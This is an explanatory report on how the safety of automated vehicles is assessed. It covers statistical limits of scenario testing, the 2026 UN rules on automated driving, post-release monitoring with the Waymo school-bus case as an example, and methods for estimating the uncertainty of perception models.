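About 800 manoeuvres were enough to bring the error down to 0.003, assuming deceleration is independent of the two speeds. Without that assumption, roughly 28,000 would be needed, ten times as many as the dataset contained. The paper suggests an error of around 0.001 for studying edge cases. Extending its fitted curves to that error gives about 54,000 manoeuvres with the assumption and 13 million without it. This extrapolation is very rough, but it shows that a dataset can look complete mainly because someone assumed independence.

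In a later paper, *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) worked out how limited data affect an estimate of risk. They tested a simple adaptive cruise control in simulation, using scenarios based on 63 hours of recorded driving. The risk for each type of scenario is the number of times it occurs per hour multiplied by the probability of a crash each time.

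Both factors are uncertain. The researchers estimated the uncertainty of the first from how much the count varied from hour to hour. For the second, they drew 1,000 new sets of scenarios at random from the recorded ones and recalculated the crash probability for each set. They also added the error from running a limited number of simulations. The last column of the table shows their estimate plus 1.645 standard deviations, which is a rough upper 95% bound.

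| Type of scenario | Number recorded | Crashes per hour | Standard deviation | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 1,300 | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.205 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 297 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 291 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.081 |

The crash rates are very high because the controller is simplified and no driver intervenes. The relative uncertainty is more informative, at 22% of the estimate for the most common scenario type and 75% for cutting in. Nearly all of it came from the small number of recorded scenarios, so more computer time would hardly have reduced it.

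A single recording could also noticeably change the result. Shortly before the 37th hour, the test car, driving at 100 km/h, approached a vehicle doing about 41 km/h, and the estimated risk for that type jumped. Most simulated crashes came from such extreme combinations, which were very rare in the data. The bounds apply only to the three types in the table. De Gelder and Op den Camp say that types missing from the data need a different approach, and suggest the methods for estimating unseen species.

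### Why full coverage is not a stopping rule

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that scenario coverage alone cannot tell a developer when to stop testing. Coverage records only which parts of the scenario list the tests have reached. It does not translate into a probability of crashing, so even at 100% coverage the developer does not know how much risk remains. Software engineers have long had the same problem with their own coverage measures.

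The paper proposes weighting the failure rate in each class of scenarios by that class's share of traffic, to estimate the probability that the car fails in a random scenario. The developer could then stop testing when this estimate is low enough that assessors will accept the risk.

Repairing many rare flaws barely makes a car safer, and most flaws may be rare. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal use.

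They also show that neither scenario-based testing nor ordinary driving is always better at finding flaws. Suppose a car has a single flaw that makes it fail in one of every 1,000 scenarios in normal traffic, and the developer can run 1,000 tests. If the tests are a random sample of traffic, they have a 63% chance of finding the flaw. The developer could instead divide the tests among ten classes of scenarios, with 100 for each. If the flaw affects only a class that makes up 1% of traffic, the car fails in 10% of that class, and 100 tests will almost certainly reveal it. If the class makes up half of traffic, the car fails in only 0.2% of it, and the chance drops to 18%.

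Simulation adds uncertainty because the simulator may not match the road. In an illustrative example from the paper, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road. The developer then shows that the simulator's near-miss rate agrees with the road rate to within 2 percentage points, and runs another 50,000 simulated scenarios. Together, these results put the true road rate between 0.7% and 5.0%. But the 500 road scenarios alone give a range of 1.8% to 5.0%, so the extra simulations add practically nothing. To narrow the range, the developer would need a simulator shown to match the road much more closely.

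### A heavy tail of surprises

The missing mass also does not determine the number of unseen types. A common estimate of the smallest plausible number is f₁² ÷ (2f₂), which gives 40 in the fleet example. The same counts do not give an upper limit.

The difference matters to a developer who hopes to fix problems one by one. Two kinds of traffic could each have a missing mass of 4 in 10,000 after the first 100,000 scenarios. The missing mass might consist of 40 types in one, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and of 40,000 types in the other, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. In both cases, the developer keeps driving and fixes every new type as soon as it appears.

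| Further scenarios | Types fixed, out of 40 | Missing mass per 10,000 | Types fixed, out of 40,000 | Missing mass per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 25 | 1.5 | 40 | 4.0 |
| 1 million | 40 | almost 0 | 400 | 3.96 |
| 10 million | 40 | almost 0 | 3,800 | 3.6 |

After a million more scenarios, the developer in the traffic with 40,000 types has fixed ten times as many problems as the other developer, but finds new problems only 1% less often than before.

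Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) makes this argument with a car that encounters an unsafe surprise once per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing reveals each about ten times, and with luck the engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same test reveals about 1% of them, and fixing those only raises the distance between surprises to 1.01 million miles.

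A distribution has a *heavy tail* when its many rare types together make up a substantial share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving cars and fixing the failures that occur, and that cars will also need to detect when they face a surprise. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to ISO 21448 and concludes that finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios for high confidence might cost too much, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough.

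Whether traffic has such a tail is an empirical question, and Koopman's slide on it has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Developers can look for signs of a heavy tail in their own data. In the traffic with 40,000 types, hardly any of the rare ones would occur twice, so f₁ ÷ n would stay almost constant as the record grew, whereas in the traffic with 40 types it would soon fall.

The calculation also assumes that each fix removes exactly one type. If training a car to recognise a child in a yellow raincoat also helps it recognise people in other unusual clothing, one fix removes many types and progress is faster. Koopman is more pessimistic in a recent essay, warning that retraining may fail even for the type it targets. He cites a *Wired* article from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that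 systems trained as a single network from sensors to steering are harder to correct, but calls this speculation.

If the tail is very heavy, fixing individual problems will barely lower the risk, but the risk may already be low enough for the car to be used. Waymo's count of serious crashes includes those caused by rare problems, however many kinds there are. Koopman thinks that getting the risk low enough without human help is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Until then, he argues, robotaxis depend on remote assistants when they meet something they can't handle. If he is right, Waymo's record is evidence about the cars and their assistants together, and it might not hold with fewer assistants per car.

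All these estimates also assume that future traffic will resemble the recorded traffic. Zhao and colleagues point out that new roads and roadworks change how often scenarios occur. If a fleet had recorded a city's traffic thoroughly before rental e-scooters arrived, its estimate of the missing mass could have been close to zero and correct for that traffic. The estimate would have been wrong within weeks of the scooters' arrival, and the developer could have discovered this only by continuing to record.

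## How regulators and monitoring deal with what testing missed

A developer who can't list every hazard before release can keep looking afterwards, and regulators increasingly require this. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems of Level 3 and above. These rules rely less on fixed tests than on a reasoned argument before release and reports from the road afterwards.

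### Two instruments with different legal effects

The two texts share most of their technical content. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose parties include the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a GTR as a non-binding template that each country can choose to turn into domestic law. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why to the forum in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

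The Regulation is due to become UN Regulation No. 185, but it is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected start as about a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. The Regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. It will then apply in every country that has neither objected nor chosen to wait.

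### What a maker has to show

The draft's safety threshold requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' association. The Alliance objects that the draft neither defines the human baseline nor explains how to demonstrate that a system matches it.

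According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, draft guidance on the rules describes the human driver as a general concept and leaves it to makers to explain how they apply it. A maker can compare the system with a model of a reference driver or with a list of things a careful driver does. The guidance favours neither approach, so two makers could meet the same threshold with evidence that nobody can compare.

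The maker also needs a *safety management system*, the company's processes for finding and controlling risks from development until the last car is out of use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the system includes regular independent audits. For each automated driving feature, the maker then writes a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests.

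The authority reviews the safety case and can run its own tests to confirm the claims. The draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) allows these tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. A test outside the domain is especially useful for unknown hazards, because it shows whether the car detects that it has left the conditions it was built for.

The rules for simulation are much more detailed than the threshold. They extend to the qualifications of the people who work on the simulator, which the Alliance considers too prescriptive. The Alliance also complains that the text doesn't define how much validation is "sufficient", so a maker can't tell when it has done enough.

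### Scenarios that nobody foresaw

A fixed test can cover only the situations somebody thought of. The 2021 rules for Level 3 motorway systems could still rely largely on fixed limits. For three types of motorway event, they used models of a human driver to separate the crashes a system must avoid from those no driver could prevent, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains. The new rules also apply to city streets, where three types of event would cover only a small share of what a system could encounter.

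Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum in March 2026 that the new texts depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). A maker could tune a learned component to a published list of tests, and passing them would then be weak evidence of how the car drives elsewhere.

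Before release, the authority audits whether the maker's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions", according to Inside Global Tech's summary. A proposal for the guidance lists four things to check: the environment, the car's behaviours, the types of scenario and the traffic rules. It states that none of them can document coverage on its own. A related proposal, on testing how the car falls back to a safe state, removes references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size and has the maker explain its choice and number of scenarios instead. A maker may still include a statistical bound on unknown hazards in its safety case, but this part of the guidance would no longer point it towards one.

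The requirement that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions" makes no exception for unforeseen events. The Alliance calls this unachievable, given blocked sensors and unpredictable road users, and would replace it with the test of unreasonable risk. The engineering society SAE proposed guidance that softens the requirement in practice. Under this guidance, if the system is involved in a collision during the maker's road tests or the authority's tests, the maker must analyse the root cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

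Finding a root cause is harder when one learned model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan raised this problem in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and proposed working out whether such models need their own requirements. The same group of experts is already planning other amendments. The United Kingdom has listed requirements in the Regulation that have no assessment method.

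Hazards that neither the manufacturer nor the authority foresaw have to be found after release. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three layers of reporting: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on trends. The triggers include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance argues that the injury trigger could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that the damage trigger could cover a car with one broken sensor.

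Consumer Reports wants companies to report the distance driven, which their crash reports to NHTSA leave out. SAE's proposed guidance strengthens the case for doing so, because whether a weakness found in the field counts as an unreasonable risk would depend on its frequency and severity.

### National thresholds

| Rules | Safety threshold | Check before release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
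| UN Regulation No. 185 | Competent and careful human driver, no unreasonable risk | Authority reviews the safety case | Due at the end of January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios | Type approval | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers, and safer roads overall | Type approval, then authorisation | Safety principles still in draft |
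| United States | No unreasonable risk | None specific to automated driving | Crash reporting and defect powers in force |

The EU rule sets parameters for the traffic scenarios, as the European Commission explains in its recitals, so it keeps more of the fixed-test approach than the UN text. The 2022 version gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit but lets manufacturers use another measure. At an average of 50 km/h, the indicative limit equals one death per 500 million km, about a quarter of the American road death rate. Under the zero-event rule, demonstrating that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours of operation without a death.

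The British government considered a safety threshold above the careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) rejects the idea because nobody has defined such a standard in measurable terms and because waiting for one would delay the safety benefits. It argues that the careful driver is already better than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this threshold and 39% opposed it. At public workshops, people tended to describe careful driving by what a driver does rather than by crash statistics.

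American law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and measurable, so Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text as regulation. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 for new voluntary guidance. China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### Claims tied to measurements

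Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the period after release. The developer sets up a monitoring process before the first car is sold, and uses it to look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that the earlier work missed. The process must also detect changes in the world, such as the arrival of rental e-scooters. For each finding, the developer judges whether the risk is still acceptable, and restricts or changes the function if it isn't. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes what follows a finding: analysing the incident, assessing its effect on safety, testing the system again and updating the safety case.

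UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicle safety cases, uses *safety performance indicators* to detect problems that testing missed, preferably before anyone gets hurt. Each indicator ties a claim in the safety case to a measured quantity and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if no crash has happened.

Suppose a safety case claims that a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters. The indicator is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of stopped school buses the fleet has met. If the fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a month, a fleet exactly at the limit would average 0.5 illegal passes a month. By the Poisson formula, it would have at least one pass in 39% of months, at least two in 9% and at least three in 1.4%. If the developer sets the alarm at three, a fleet at the limit would set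 it off by chance about once in 70 months, so three passes in a month are strong evidence against the claim. If the safety case had claimed that the car *never* illegally passes a stopped bus, a single pass would disprove it.

The top-level claim, that the car injures fewer people than a human driver would, may still be true at this point, but the indicator shows that one of its supporting reasons has failed.

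An indicator of this kind counts illegal passes of school buses even when nobody understands their cause, just as a count of false brakings includes those with unknown triggers. But somebody had to think of school buses to write the claim. A broader indicator, such as traffic violations per 1,000 km, doesn't depend on that foresight, though a few illegal bus passes could go unnoticed among hundreds of trivial violations. The measurement can also fail, because a car that doesn't recognise that the bus has stopped for children may record neither an encounter nor a violation in its own log.

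General measures of danger have similar limits. GlobalAutoRegs summarises work in which the European Commission tested some of them on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash about 88% of the time, and the time to collision did so 83% of the time. Normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms based on either measure would probably be false. Neither measure would probably flag a car that rolls slowly past a stopped bus.

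### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car steering around such a bus while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the lights or the stop arm from there. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened, given how far the fleet had driven.

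In November the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year in August. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November, about eight weeks after the Atlanta video, and filed a recall in December. NHTSA's recall record covers 3,067 vehicles.

School buses were a known condition. Every American driver learns the rule about stopping for them, and Waymo had programmed its cars to follow it. But the company had not discovered that its software would sometimes drive on anyway. The flaw is easy to describe, yet the fleet had driven about 100 million miles before regulators took it up.

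The update did not fix the problem. The district reported more passes after it, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry. The same district also tried to help train the cars, but that attempt failed.

Waymo reported no injuries from these passes, so they did not appear in the crash statistics, which looked excellent throughout. They also would not have met the injury or towing triggers in the UN rules. The evidence in Austin came from cameras on the buses, not from the company's own monitoring. Calculating a rate from the 19 passes would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. A rate of one pass per 1,000 encounters would mean the fleet met roughly 19,000 stopped buses in Austin in three months.

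### Who bears the cost of discovery

Monitoring after release finds unknown hazards only after the public encounters them. The children leaving those buses, for example, had not agreed to help find a software flaw. Koopman and Widen's objection to accepting present risk for future benefit also applies here. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars. In a 2026 survey, 89% wanted companies to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

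Companies usually say they deal with hazards that testing missed by releasing their cars in stages. Suppose an unknown hazard causes one dangerous event per million km, each car drives 200 km a day, somebody notices the first event, and the repair takes eight weeks. During the repair, a fleet of 100 cars would have about one more event, while a fleet of 10,000 would have about 112. Starting with a small fleet therefore prevents most of the later events, though not the first.

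Staging stops helping when a hazard is rare enough. By the same arithmetic, if the hazard causes one event per 100 million km, the 100 cars would take almost 14 years, on average, to encounter it once. No company waits that long, so rare hazards first appear when the fleet is already large. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices the first event and that the first repair works, and neither happened in Austin.

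A company can also limit exposure once it knows about a hazard. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus pickup and drop-off hours, and Waymo declined. The restriction would have reduced service by some hours on school days and removed nearly all the danger. The hazard was already known by then, so the need to discover it no longer justified exposing children to it.

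The remaining reply is that human drivers pass stopped buses too, and that new drivers also put other people at risk while they learn. The Department for Transport considers it unrealistic to expect no collisions from automated vehicles, and Waymo's crash record suggests that people are safer around its cars than around human drivers. These are good reasons to let the fleet operate, but weak reasons to tolerate a specific fault that the company could avoid by parking its cars for a few hours. A software fault also affects every car running that software, while a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. A software repair can reach the whole fleet within days, which is an advantage over human drivers if the repair works.

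## How a model's uncertainty is estimated and what is guaranteed

If a car's perception software reliably estimated how likely each of its outputs was to be wrong, the car could slow down the first time it met something the software handled badly. It would then depend less on outside observers, such as the cameras on Austin's school buses. Researchers have developed many ways to make such estimates, but most carry no guarantee, and the existing guarantees apply to averages over many cases.

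Pedestrian detection is a convenient task for comparing methods of estimating uncertainty. A detector takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1.

### Noise and ignorance

At dusk, a person and a post 80 metres away may produce the same few grey pixels, so even the best possible detector would sometimes confuse them. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. A detector may also be uncertain about a person in a wheelchair who is in plain view, because its training images included hardly any wheelchairs. This uncertainty is epistemic, and training on more images of wheelchairs should reduce it.

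To measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, researchers often train several networks for the same task and compare their answers. They measure uncertainty as *entropy*, which is 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average probability. The aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the rest, which comes from their disagreement. The table shows this calculation for two networks.

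| Probability of a pedestrian, by network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses a case like the last row to show that researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. After training, only two models still fit the data, one giving a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. By the formula above, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the models disagree completely. Other researchers measure it by how many models still fit the data, so for them it is close to zero, with only two left. Still others measure it by how far the image lies from the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

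Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data can't remove it, and others call it epistemic because a better model could. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional variable can reduce noise that looked irreducible. For instance, a thermal camera might distinguish the person from the post.

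*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. One defines it as disagreement between possible models, and the other as the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. In the paper's counterexample, no amount of the usual data reduces the uncertainty, but one observation of a different kind resolves it. Similarly, collecting more summer drives would not help a developer reduce a model's uncertainty about snow.

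The two estimates are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. The aleatoric estimate was about as good as the epistemic one at picking out unfamiliar images. This may not matter when a car only has to decide whether to slow down, since total uncertainty is enough for that. It matters more for unknown hazards, because if the epistemic estimate also rises whenever an image is merely blurred, a high value is weak evidence that the car has met something new.

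### Scores and calibration

The score that a detector already produces can serve as an uncertainty estimate without extra computing. The network computes a number z for each class, and the function 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a value between 0 and 1, so z = 3 becomes 0.95. Reading 0.95 as a probability assumes that the detector is right in 95% of the cases with that score, which ordinary training does not ensure.

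*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, engineers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that were correct. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

| Average score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 5 points |
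| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
| 0.95 | 500 | 440 | 88% | 7 points |

The *expected calibration error* weights each gap by the bin's share of the detections:

0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5 percentage points

This detector is overconfident in every bin. *Temperature scaling* corrects overconfidence by dividing z by one number, the temperature. At a temperature of 2, z = 3 becomes 1.5 and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.82. The developer picks the temperature that best fits the outcomes on labelled images kept out of training. The method takes very little computation and doesn't change how detections rank by score, but one temperature may not suit all kinds of images. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, also tests two more flexible corrections. Platt scaling fits a shift as well as a scale, and isotonic regression fits a curve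 that can take any shape as long as it never falls.

A low calibration error doesn't make the scores useful. In the example, 735 of the 1,000 detections are correct, so a detector that scored every detection 0.735 would have no calibration error, but its scores would not help a car tell a pedestrian from a shadow. Errors can also cancel within a bin, for instance if scores are too high in fog and too low in sunshine. The *Brier score* avoids the first problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the detection is correct and 0 if it isn't, and lower is better. The constant score of 0.735 gets 0.195, while the overconfident detector in the table gets about 0.177.

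There is a bigger gap for pedestrians, because calibration covers only the boxes the detector returns. A pedestrian the detector misses has no box, no score and no row in the table. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out that a miss leaves no trace while the car is driving.

### Ensembles, dropout and evidence

A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks with the same design that start training from different random values. When they all find the same pedestrian, the software averages their boxes and uses the spread to estimate how far off the position may be, which a single score does not express. The method assumes that the networks disagree where they are likely to be wrong, but they will agree if they have all learned the same mistake from the same images.

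A Bayesian calculation would consider every possible setting of a network's weights and give more influence to those that fit the training data well. Nobody can do this exactly for tens of millions of weights. *Monte Carlo dropout* approximates it. The method runs an image through the network several times, switching off a new random selection of units each time, and measures how much the results vary. It needs only one trained network, but assumes that switching off units at random imitates the real uncertainty about the weights. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) cites an argument that ensembles generally do better because their members are less alike.

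In *GroupEnsemble* (2026), Yang, Popović and colleagues, several of them at Mercedes-Benz, compared these methods on 500 images of city streets, with five networks or five runs each. The time is for the *decoder*, the last part of the network. The quality score also rewards good estimates of position uncertainty.

| Method | Decoder time | Parameters | Calibration error | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
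| Plain scores | 10.7 ms | 43 million | 11.8% | 9.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 18.4 ms | 43 million | 10.9% | 18.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 53.4 ms | 89 million | 9.8% | 19.3 |

The five ensemble members shared the first part of the network, and five complete networks would need about 216 million parameters. Dropout was fast because the researchers ran its five passes in parallel. Both methods doubled the quality score, largely because the plain detector doesn't estimate position uncertainty. They improved calibration only modestly.

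How the software merges the results can matter more than the method. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that extracts five sets of detections from one network. Averaging the five scores for each object raised the calibration error above the plain detector's, to 14.1%. Taking the highest score and multiplying it by the share of sets that contained the object lowered the error to 10.4%. For example, if two of the five sets contain a pedestrian and the higher score is 0.9, the final score is 0.36.

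*Evidential networks* need only one network and one run. They output an amount of evidence for each class, which works like a count of similar cases. With evidence a for a pedestrian and b against,

probability = (a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (a + b + 2)

Evidence of 8 for one class and 0 for the other gives the first class a probability of 90%, with an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 80 and 8 gives the same probability, but an uncertainty of 0.02. The method assumes that a network can learn to output sensible amounts of evidence, although its training data don't include them. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), on detecting drones, cites a finding by Durasov and colleagues that the standard training formulas don't carry over directly to object detection. Nearly all of an image is background, which makes the network underconfident about the objects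 it finds.

### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees anything about how often the detector will be wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares two methods that do offer guarantees. Both treat the detector as a black box and rely on a separate set of labelled cases.

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and the developer wants a range that misses the true distance at most 10% of the time. The developer takes 999 calibration cases, which are images with known distances that were not used in training. Each case gets a score that is higher for worse estimates, in this example the error in metres. The developer sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest. If it is 1.5 metres,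 every new estimate gets a range of plus or minus 1.5 metres, so a pedestrian with an estimated distance of 20 metres should be between 18.5 and 21.5 metres away.

To see why this works, add the unknown score of the new case to the list, which makes 1,000 scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The range contains the true distance exactly when the new score is no larger than the 900th smallest calibration score, which means that it ranks among the lowest 900. The probability of this is

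900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%

In general, with n calibration cases and an error rate α, the developer uses the score whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. The prediction set then contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that this holds for any model and any way of scoring. A poor model produces large prediction sets, but they still contain the truth as often as required.

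The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. This holds if the cases are drawn independently and at random from the same traffic. It fails if the calibration images were taken in summer and the car is then driven in snow, or if hundreds of successive images of one pedestrian are followed by an image of another.

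A fixed range of 1.5 metres is probably too wide for nearby pedestrians and too narrow for distant ones. The developer can instead divide each error by an uncertainty estimate, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions, and use the ratio as the score. If the 900th smallest ratio is 2, the range is plus or minus 0.4 metres for a pedestrian whose predicted positions have a spread of 0.2 metres, and plus or minus 3 metres for one whose predicted positions have a spread of 1.5 metres. The spread need not be calibrated, because the conformal step corrects its scale.

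Missed pedestrians need a different version, *conformal risk control*. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extend it to object detectors. Their first step, as Taylor and colleagues explain, sets the score below which the detector discards a box. Lowering this threshold finds more objects but causes more false alarms. The developer picks the highest threshold for which

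R × n ÷ (n + 1) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average share of objects missed in the n calibration images. The second term treats the next image as if the detector missed everything in it. With 999 images and a limit of 10%, R must be no more than 9.91%. If the detector fails to find too many objects at any threshold, no threshold meets the limit.

Taylor and colleagues tried this in bad weather, setting a separate threshold for each type of weather and a limit of 20% on missed objects, which is very weak. On new images the detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of the objects and raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On night images from another collection, keeping to the same limit resulted in 43 to 117 false alarms per image, and a car that braked for all of them could hardly move.

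Some researchers have also used conformal prediction to bound how often a whole system fails. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, show that this is a mistake. Suppose 999 test runs are each scored 1 if they end in a collision and 0 if they end safely. At an error rate of 10%, the conformal set for the next run is "safe" if fewer than 100 runs ended in a collision. Otherwise it is "safe or collision", which always includes the actual outcome.

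If the true collision rate is 12%, about 98% of such test series produce the set with both outcomes, so the guarantee easily holds. The other 2% produce "safe", and every developer who concludes from this that the collision rate is below 10% is wrong. To test directly whether the rate is below 10%, a developer can use an ordinary confidence bound, of which the zero-event rule is the simplest case.

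### Uncertainty wrappers

Such a bound is the core of the *uncertainty wrapper*, which Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE. A wrapper does not change the detector's answer but adds an upper bound on the probability that it is wrong. The bound depends on conditions the car can observe, such as rain or the distance to the pedestrian. The German specification DIN SPEC 92005 uses wrappers as an example, according to Fraunhofer IESE.

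The developer first records, for many labelled cases, the conditions and whether the detector was right. An algorithm then builds a decision tree. It finds the condition that best separates right answers from wrong ones, splits the cases there, and splits each part again in the same way. The developer runs a second set of cases, representative of real use, through the finished tree and counts the errors in each group. The upper limit is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still occur with a probability of 5%. On the road, the software finds the group that matches the current conditions and reads off its limit. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

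| Group | Cases | Errors | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, dry | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Near, rain | 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 1.4% |
| Far, dry | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 6.3% |
| Far, rain | 200 | 40 | 20% | 25% |

Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the four is too low can approach 20%. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring a higher confidence level. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) used 99.99% in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. They simulated pedestrians up to 25 metres away in a German town. They built the tree from about 1.2 million cases in which they varied the weather evenly. They then calibrated it on 402,000 cases and evaluated it on another 401,000, with the weather in both sets drawn from ten years of records.

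The wrapper's Brier score was 0.122, whereas using the overall error rate as the estimate for every case would have scored 0.203. Its uncertainty estimates were almost never too low, but they jump at the boundaries between groups, so a pedestrian at 15.1 metres may get a very different limit from one at 14.9. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother replacements for the tree. Only the random forest, which averages many trees, had a better Brier score (0.119), but it appeared far more overconfident.

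That last comparison may be unfair to the smoother methods. The measure of overconfidence compares each estimate with the error rate among the cases that share it, but a smooth method can give nearly every case a different estimate. The error rate for a single case is either 0% or 100%, so even a good estimate looks unreliable. The results for the smoothest trees fit this explanation, since unreliability makes up nearly all of their Brier score.

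A wrapper also estimates the probability that the car is outside the conditions it was built for, for example by checking its position. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a component that recognises stop signs and may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning. For the developer to be 99.99% confident that it meets this limit, the component must miss fewer than 149 stop signs in 100,000 test images of them.

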